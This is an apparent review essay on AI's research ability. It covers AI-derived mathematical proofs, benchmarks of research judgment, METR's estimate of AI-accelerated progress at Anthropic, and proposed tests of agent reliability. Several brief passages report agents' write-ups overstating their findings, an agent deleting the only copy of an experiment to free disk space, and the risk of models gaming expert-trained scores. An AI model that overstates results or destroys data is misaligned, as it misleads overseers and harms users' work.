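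On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. His casual post gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a different proof checker from Lean. The map disproves the conjecture for three or more variables but doesn't settle the case of two.

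Anyone can check the map by multiplying out its determinant and finding two points that it sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

### Fluids that become infinitely fast

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them always stays smooth. In September OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't, because the equations can give an infinite speed at some point if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent ran the whole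 time, their work adds up to a century. Scientific American reported that a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, confirmed the result.

The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge on a related problem. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach and the agents carried it out, which would make the result much weaker evidence that LLMs can come up with their own ideas.

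On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. This is a stronger result, because nobody can attribute the infinite speed to a specially designed force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. AI did much of the work on both proofs, and both have versions that a computer can check, according to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

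### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. A generalized version implies similar limits for groups of primes, such as those that end in 7.

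Alpöge released a proof of both on the same day as the fluid results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial of degree D that vanishes M times over at each of the N solutions. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones, so

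N ≤ D/M,

and a larger M gives a tighter limit. This is hard to copy for ordinary numbers, because repeated zeros involve derivatives, and a whole number has no derivative.

Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the research toward another case where they might work. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would imitate repeated zeros. Claude suggested using √X links to study the primes up to X, or a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and said there were tens of others like it. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

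The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
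- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further checks also confirmed the generalized version. The theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

Opinions differ on how new the proof's ideas are. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. Alpöge and the Lean and Mathlib communities call some of the ideas new. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which human experts found baffling and later admired.

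It is too early to say who is right, because hardly anyone understands the whole proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the guide still depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

### Thirty-two problems out of a hundred

Companies choose which results to announce, so a few famous successes could be misleading. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead starts from a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

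A ranking by mentions measures how much people discuss a problem, not how difficult or important it is. It favors old problems with well-known names and problems in large fields. A deep question that only 20 specialists can state will rank low. If the list contains related problems, one proof can also add several to the count. And the count includes results that people obtained with heavy AI assistance, so it doesn't show what AI can do alone.

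ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses a different method, combining LLMs' pairwise comparisons of problems by importance into a ranking. The ranking therefore depends on which problems the models judge important. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 372 results from another unreleased model in October, including apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on that list. The two rankings have different flaws, but AI has resolved many prominent problems on both.

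In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes were answers to questions posed by Erdős, so the successes might have come from a special kind of problem. That was no longer true by November, because the October results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

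Counterexamples, which may only require a good search, were a minority of AI's results in two sets of results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October results, 78 of 372. The unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples were therefore not typical of AI's results.

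The claim that LLMs cannot do original work is false if "original" means proving something important that nobody had proved before. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already reached this conclusion in July, calling the unit distance result and others an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Critics can still argue that the LLM deserves little of the credit, or that "original" should mean something more.

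### How much did people contribute?

Marcus says that Alpöge's guidance was critical to the Riemann proof and that current AI could not have found it alone. He is right about the guidance. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student, chose the ideas to combine and found the setting in which to try them. Nobody has tested whether the same model could find the proof without him. But his guidance doesn't account for the whole proof, since he credits Claude with tens of striking steps and with the length of the chain.

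The October results are better evidence of what a model can do without such guidance. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints. But OpenAI's staff are unlikely to have known the key ideas for hundreds of problems, across the whole of mathematics, that mathematicians had failed to solve.

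Many of the ideas did come from people, but less directly. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object from the study of dynamical systems. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his trick and two papers based on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", and his reaction deserves some weight because he knows the trick better than almost anyone and hadn't used it to solve those problems.

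Mathematicians also take most of their tools from other people. If using a published idea in an unexpected place is mere recombination, so is much of the best human mathematics. A critic who wants to call the October results unoriginal would need a stricter standard and would have to apply it to people too.

### Was it brute force?

Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue implies that the Riemann proof was produced by brute force. If brute force means trying candidates one after another, it can't explain a proof that covers infinitely many cases.

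Even the Jacobian counterexample was beyond a blind search. A cubic polynomial in three variables has 20 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 60. If each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible maps. A computer testing a billion maps a second would need more than a trillion years, and it might find nothing, because a counterexample could require polynomials of higher degree. Finding the counterexample therefore required choosing where to look, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

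Brute force can also mean using a great deal of computing power, as OpenAI did when it used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. Its October results don't fit that description. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of those results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, excluding the cost of training the model. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of those, or about 234. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Paying a mathematician for a few months would cost more, so these results also count against the view that LLMs are too expensive for research in mathematics.

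The length of the Riemann proof is also weak evidence of brute force. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore not essential to the argument.

### What the proof checker did

A proof checker such as Lean can certify a finished proof or give a model feedback while the model is still working on one.

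Certifying a proof adds nothing to its ideas. People checked the unit distance proof themselves, and only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The model may have used Lean on parts of the others, but a full formal check wasn't necessary for a result.

Feedback probably matters much more. In a proof of 17 million lines, an unnoticed error near the beginning could invalidate everything that depends on it. Lean detects such errors in time to repair them, so LeCun's formula for compounding errors doesn't describe these proofs. Marcus is right that this help is hard to get in medicine or business, and that mathlib represents years of human work. This is a good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. But it doesn't justify crediting Lean with the discovery, because Lean rejected bad steps but wasn't the source of the idea to use a chain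 of √X theta lifts.

A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone leaves a condition out of a conjecture when translating it into Lean, a model may prove or refute the wrong statement, and Lean will accept the proof. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because the statement it proved was already in mathlib. For the October results, someone has to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

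### Solving problems and posing them

In all four cases, people had asked the question long before the model answered it. The model had a precise statement to prove or refute, and people were already interested in the answer. These results are therefore consistent with Zahavy's argument that LLMs cannot come up with new principles, and with Gangloff's bet that they will not invent a valuable new kind of mathematical object.

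There is a little evidence that a model can find a result nobody asked for. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function in the attempt. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research. Recognizing a useful by-product is part of research, but Claude did so while working on a question someone had given it. That is much easier than deciding that a new question is worth years of work.

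Solving a problem can also require new theory, as it did for Galois. The Riemann proof or the October papers may contain concepts as useful as his groups, but nobody has identified one yet. This is only weak evidence that they contain none, because a concept's value becomes clear when other people use it. Galois's main work was published 14 years after his death, and the oldest of these AI results is about six months old.

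People can use a new idea only once they have understood it, unless they leave that to AI as well. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them. One of those papers gives a method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout science and engineering, that takes a number of steps proportional to

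n · (log n)^0.9999999999999

for n pieces of data. The standard method takes a number proportional to n log n. The improvement is far too small to matter in practice, as Aaronson says, but it shows that n log n isn't the limit.

Marcus could reasonably say that a proof no human understands has added little to mathematics so far, but that criticism is about the proof's current value to people, not the model's ability to find it.

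### Old techniques and open problems

AI has also made progress by applying an old human technique more thoroughly. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Epoch AI includes the search for curves of large rank in its collection of open problems, and a program can check any candidate.

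Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new curves are real discoveries, but they don't show that AI can invent a search method. This result fits the critics' description of LLMs much better than the Riemann proof does.

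Yam News reported in late November that several Millennium Prize problems were still open. They included P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of particle physics. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were also open, though OpenAI had published partial results on both. These problems may require a kind of theory that LLMs can't build, but mathematicians haven't solved them either, so their being unsolved isn't yet evidence of a difference between people and models.

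## Research where results cannot be checked quickly

Lean's community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. Most research has no comparably fast way to check results. A biologist may wait months to find out whether a hypothesis is true, and a researcher who chooses the wrong project may not realize it for years. If LLMs succeed in mathematics because results can be checked quickly, as Marcus suspects, they should do much worse at this kind of work. So far they mostly do, though the studies are small and nearly all of them are about AI research, the field that AI companies most want to automate.

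### Whole research projects

InnovationEval, a benchmark from Epoch AI, tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. The first target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had never seen the SDPO paper, so they couldn't recall the answer. Agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement their methods achieved. If SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, a method that raised it to 51.5 would get 15%.

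*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best result was in fact 15%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. That may be the more worrying failure, because an agent that mistakes a tiny gain for success has no reason to keep looking for a better method.

The comparison is harsh because a published method is a success selected from many attempts, most of which failed and were never published. The 15% therefore doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher on the same budget. It is also based on a single method.

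Two newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO. Their training data included the method, so we can't tell whether they were more inventive or just remembered something useful. But if they knew about SDPO and still fell short of it, part of the difficulty is probably getting a method to work rather than thinking of it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had answered but not yet published, so that the agents could not simply recall the answers. The researchers who had answered the questions judged the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, so they apparently didn't fail because they couldn't write and run the code.

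However, two projects are a very small sample. An agent that produced acceptable work half the time would still fail both one time in four. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, so they were well informed but perhaps inclined to prefer their own approach.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that looks more successful, the AI Scientist. It comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In one mode it starts from code templates that people supply, and in another it explores without them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

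That workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so the paper did not have to be very good. If the system submitted three papers, each with only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about half the time.

Reviewers who read only the paper can also miss problems in the work behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) therefore evaluates agents' papers using both an automated reviewer and reviewers who also examine the underlying material. It concludes that the automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", that the closer inspection revealed three kinds of failure, and that the agents were not limited by a shortage of computing power.

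### Telling a good idea from a bad one

A researcher has to decide which ideas deserve months of work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect this part of research.

TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, is an exception. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and the test compares its choice with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the labels 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that people would score 77%.

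With only 92 pairs, luck can change a model's score a lot. The 95% interval around the best model's score runs from about 50% to 70%. The score is clearly below the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The other new models scored near chance. A model that guessed on every pair would score between 40% and 60% in most runs, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that Astra prefers bad proposals. The more important finding is that the newer models showed no improvement on the test, although they are much better at programming and mathematics.

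LLMs have done better when the right answer was a measured result. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. Researchers can check such a prediction by trying both ideas, and a developer can collect thousands of past examples to train on. Nobody has tried all the proposals in TASTE, so its labels record what experts think of them.

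A model that understood the proposals should agree with experts more often than chance. Experts can be wrong, and a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them, but that is unlikely to explain scores near 50%.

### METR's judgment tasks

When METR updated its time horizons in November, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that a program can't score. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a model could pass without having the ability being tested. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful.

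METR judged Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than actual usefulness, since METR didn't want to use any of the designs. Even so, the change is a noticeable improvement in one year on a task that nobody can check automatically.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had only a few such judgment tasks. This makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. The verdict on evaluation design came from the staff of one organization, who know exactly what they need and might also reject most designs from outside researchers.

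### Agents with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the most favorable experiment, which took place at Anthropic. AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. They looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

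Agents got a score even when a method failed, so they could keep trying others. Persistence may explain much of their success. If each idea had a 5% chance of beating the best human idea, an agent that tried 60 ideas would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

Finding a better method this way is still useful research, and it takes little judgment about which ideas are promising if each test takes few resources. But people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. A method can also improve the score more than the behavior, for instance by making a model less flattering only in the situations the test covers. What works on a small model may also not work on a large one.

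InnovationEval suggests that fast checking is not the full explanation. Its agents could measure their progress too, but they still achieved little. One possible reason is that Epoch AI compared them with a proven method, whereas Chen and colleagues compared theirs with researchers' ideas. Another is that good new training methods are rare, so even with a score to guide it, an agent would need many more experiments, or a better idea of where to look, to find one.

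### Hypotheses that laboratories confirmed

Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several LLM agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, has had some success outside AI research. Celik and Al-Hashimi write that it generated hypotheses "whose selected predictions were subsequently confirmed in the laboratory". This is evidence against the claim that LLMs can only repeat established knowledge. It doesn't refute Zahavy's argument about Einstein, because a hypothesis can be new and correct without being a new principle.

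When scientists select which hypotheses to test, the confirmed ones show that an LLM system can produce a good hypothesis, but not how many bad ones the scientists had to sort through. Suppose the system proposes 100 hypotheses, scientists test the five they find most plausible, and three turn out to be true. The success rate in the laboratory is 60%, but part of the credit belongs to the scientists' selection. If the other 97 were all false, only 3% of the system's hypotheses were true.

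Celik and Al-Hashimi think that AI has made generating ideas much faster than checking them. They call the unfinished checks "verification debt", which grows when researchers build on an AI's suggestion before anyone has tested it. Laboratories where AI designs experiments and robots carry them out could speed up some checks. They won't help much if the process being studied is slow, as when a trial has to follow patients for five years.

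### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI were useless for research without quick answers, it should have sped up the development of new models only a little. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI speeds up this work. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

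METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, to compare the pace of progress since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
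| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall conclusion | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, if only public models counted, one could also argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations influenced the result.

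Progress could have sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI.

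Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones.

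### How much of the work is AI doing?

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that better methods normally account for a share s of progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double overall progress, methods must then improve k times as fast, where

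k = 1 + 1/s.

k is 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Cotra estimates that k is between 2.5 and 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's numbers are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes researchers' work, but it also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement ∝ √(work × computing power for experiments).

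If the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to increase by a factor of k², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

If Cotra's figure of a tenfold speed-up is right, AI must also help with the judgment involved in choosing and interpreting experiments, unless that takes up less than a tenth of researchers' time. If it took up a fifth of their time and AI didn't help with it, they could work at most five times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest.

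The figure may well be wrong, since it comes from a simple model and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a less complete change, in which AI systems in some projects propose and test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. Researchers trying to raise a benchmark score can see whether it rose, so AI may be speeding up the part of AI research that is easiest to check. The assessment is good evidence that LLMs do valuable research work inside a leading company, but much weaker evidence that they could decide what the company should work on.

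### A limit or a lag?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they are not calling it a dead end. But we would expect a growing gap if today's training methods can't teach judgment.

Reinforcement learning is probably harder to apply to research whose results cannot be checked quickly, because it needs a score for each of a very large number of attempts. A program can score code in seconds, but an expert has to read a research proposal to score it. Developers can train a second model to imitate the expert's scores, but the first model may then learn to sound convincing rather than do good research. This could produce inflated write-ups like those in InnovationEval, though nobody has shown that it caused them.

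The problem is more serious when scores are slow as well as expensive. If a model needs 100,000 scored attempts, and an expert spends an hour on each and charges $200, the scores cost $20 million, which the leading companies can easily afford. But if each score arrives only after six months, when the project has succeeded or failed, and the model has to improve over 20 rounds of attempts, the training would take ten years. Hiring more experts wouldn't shorten it.

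Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, thinks judgment is just a couple of years behind. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), he argues that how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but more slowly. He also thinks skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other tasks.

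His best evidence on judgment is a benchmark from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and the benchmark measures how closely a model's scores match theirs. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues they will match experts in the first half of 2028. Models have also improved at commercial legal work. In March, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a demanding benchmark, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

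These results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can make no progress without automatic checks. But once enough expert scores exist, a developer can train a model to match them, and the model could learn what experts tend to like without learning to recognize a flaw they would all miss. In another of Todd's examples, a test of research taste, models design experiments to improve a result with as little computing power as possible. Models have improved quickly at this test, but its outcome is measurable, so it is weak evidence about their ability to choose research whose value emerges years later. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other skills.

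TASTE is the clearest evidence against the view that judgment simply follows other abilities after a delay, because newer models did not beat older ones on it. But with only 92 pairs, a real improvement of five percentage points could easily go undetected. METR's evaluation-design task is just as small and showed the opposite trend.

We can't tell from a growing gap which explanation is right, because the gap can grow even when the lag is constant. Suppose the length of task a model can complete grows tenfold each year in two kinds of work, and one kind is always two years behind. When models can do 27-hour tasks in the leading kind, they can do 16-minute tasks in the other. A year earlier, the figures would have been 2.7 hours and 1.6 minutes. The gap has grown from under 3 hours to almost 27, but the lag is still two years. To show that judgment is falling further behind, researchers would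 need evidence that the lag is getting longer, and nobody has enough data for that.

The evidence so far fits a lag in LLMs' judgment better than a complete inability, at least for judgments that experts can score or that an experiment can settle within weeks. There is hardly any evidence either way for decisions that take years to prove right or wrong. People learn to make such decisions from a few dozen projects over a career. A model that needed 100,000 projects could never get that many, so the dispute about judgment depends on whether LLMs can learn from few examples.

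Todd expects that better learning algorithms could remove this obstacle, perhaps within a year, because a company can check whether a new algorithm works. But when Epoch AI asked its agents to invent a better training method, the best of them achieved 15% of what people had achieved.

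## How the claim can be tested

No result can refute the claim that LLMs can't do long tasks until someone specifies how long the tasks are, how often an agent has to succeed and how much it may spend. The claim that they will manage it eventually is just as hard to refute. A test can settle the disagreement only if each side says beforehand what result would change its mind.

### Planting errors in long runs

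LeCun's argument about compounding errors depends on how many errors agents fail to repair, so researchers should measure that directly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people look for the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Programming agents tended to miss their mistakes but recover anyway, because they got detailed feedback from the software. Agents operating a computer more often noticed a mistake but did not recover from it.

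These figures don't show how much harm a mistake does, because an agent that makes one is probably working on a hard task and might have failed anyway. The same doubt applies to another of their findings, that a step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Suppose that half the steps are wrong in one run out of ten, because the task is hard, and 1% are wrong in the other runs. Even if no error causes another, a step is wrong 43% of the time after an error and 3.6% of the time after a correct step, a ratio of about 12.

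Researchers can remove this doubt by planting errors. They stop an agent partway through a task and copy its files, notes and context. They insert a mistake taken from a real failed run into one copy and leave the other unchanged. The agent then continues from each copy to the end of the task.

Suppose they do this 400 times, and the agent finishes the task in 280 of the untouched copies and 210 of the altered ones. If a repaired run is as likely to succeed as an untouched one, the agent repaired 210/280, or 75%, of the planted errors, and the rest were fatal. Suppose also that the agent makes one such error per hour of human working time. It then makes a fatal error every four hours on average, and half of all runs hit one within 2.8 hours. For a later model that makes errors at the same rate but repairs 97.5% of them, half of all runs would hit a fatal error within about 28 hours, ten times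 as long.

Evaluators need to report results separately for errors that soon make a test fail and errors that nothing will expose, because a good average could come entirely from the first, easier kind. They also have to include damage in the final check, since in one run that counted as solved, an agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

Testers who plant an error don't have to search for it, which helps because models often fail to find mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best results were 26.8% on programming and 32.3% on computer use. *ReflectPO* (2026) uses an AI judge to measure how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, makes and repairs errors. It reports at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, but those figures depend on the judge's accuracy.

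LeCun's argument would be much weaker if the share of fatal errors, including those that no test catches, kept falling with each new generation of models. The optimists' case would be hard to defend if that share stopped falling while benchmark scores kept rising, because the higher scores would then probably come from tasks where tests catch the errors.

### Does the failure rate rise during a task?

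As Zhao showed, we can't infer from success rates on tasks of different lengths whether the failure rate changes within a task. Researchers could instead run a model many times on the same 16-hour task, with a hidden check after every four hours' worth of work. The table gives three invented results. Each percentage is the share of runs on track at the start of a period that fail during it.

| Part of the task | Rising rate | Constant rate | Falling rate |
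| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours 0–4 | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| Hours 4–8 | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Hours 8–12 | 18% | 16% | 10% |
| Hours 12–16 | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| Runs that finish | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A test that scores only the final result can't distinguish these agents, but they would do very differently on a 32-hour task. The agent with the rising rate would finish about 10% of the time if its rate kept rising by four points per period. The agent with the constant rate would finish 25% of the time, and the one with the falling rate would finish 36% of the time if its rate stayed at 8%.

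The last four hours of a task may simply be harder than the first four. To check, researchers can give a fresh agent the correct state of the work at hour 12 and compare it with agents that have been working since the start. In Zhao's short chains of calculations, a fresh start reduced errors. If it also reduces them on real projects, something harmful is building up in the context. If the agents that worked from the start do better, what they have learned about the project helps more than the clutter in their context hurts, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the compounding argument.

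Whether agents are too expensive depends on the cost of each accepted result. Suppose a run costs $50, checking the result costs $60, and 40% of results are good enough to accept. Each accepted result then costs an average of ($50 + $60)/0.4 = $275, which is less than a professional who charges $600 for the same work but more than one who charges $200.

### First attempts in an unfamiliar world

We still don't know whether the models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 had been trained on similar games. A stricter test would use new kinds of environments, such as a laboratory with made-up chemistry, that the designers finish only after the developers have frozen the models' weights. Each model and each person would get one attempt. All the models would use the same harness, one that preserves their reasoning between actions. The designers would retire the environments after the test, because data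 from them would have passed through the companies' servers.

The results should list actions, computing power and cost separately. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as people but cost roughly ten times as much, and a single score would not show both facts. The human results should also include people who give up.

If models do about as well as people on new games of a familiar type but far worse in a new kind of environment, practice probably explains much of their success. If their performance drops no more than people's does in the new environment, the claim that LLMs can't learn from a few examples is wrong for environments like these.

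Sutton's objection needs a longer test, because it concerns what a worker learns over months. Researchers could set up an invented company and give the same week of tasks to four workers: an agent with notes from eleven earlier weeks there, the same agent without notes, a person with eleven weeks' experience and a newcomer. Sutton would expect experience to save the person a larger share of their time than notes save the agent. For example, the person's time might fall from 40 hours to 20, but the agent's only from 10 hours to 9. If notes saved the agent half its time too, fixed weights would not be much of a handicap in that job. Adding an agent that updates its weights as it works would test Sutton's alternative.

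### Asking an old model for a later discovery

In January 2026 Zahavy called LLMs "structurally incapable" of jumping to new premises, so one clear success would refute him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in February. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as AGI, but failure would mean much less because almost no physicist of 1911 would have passed either.

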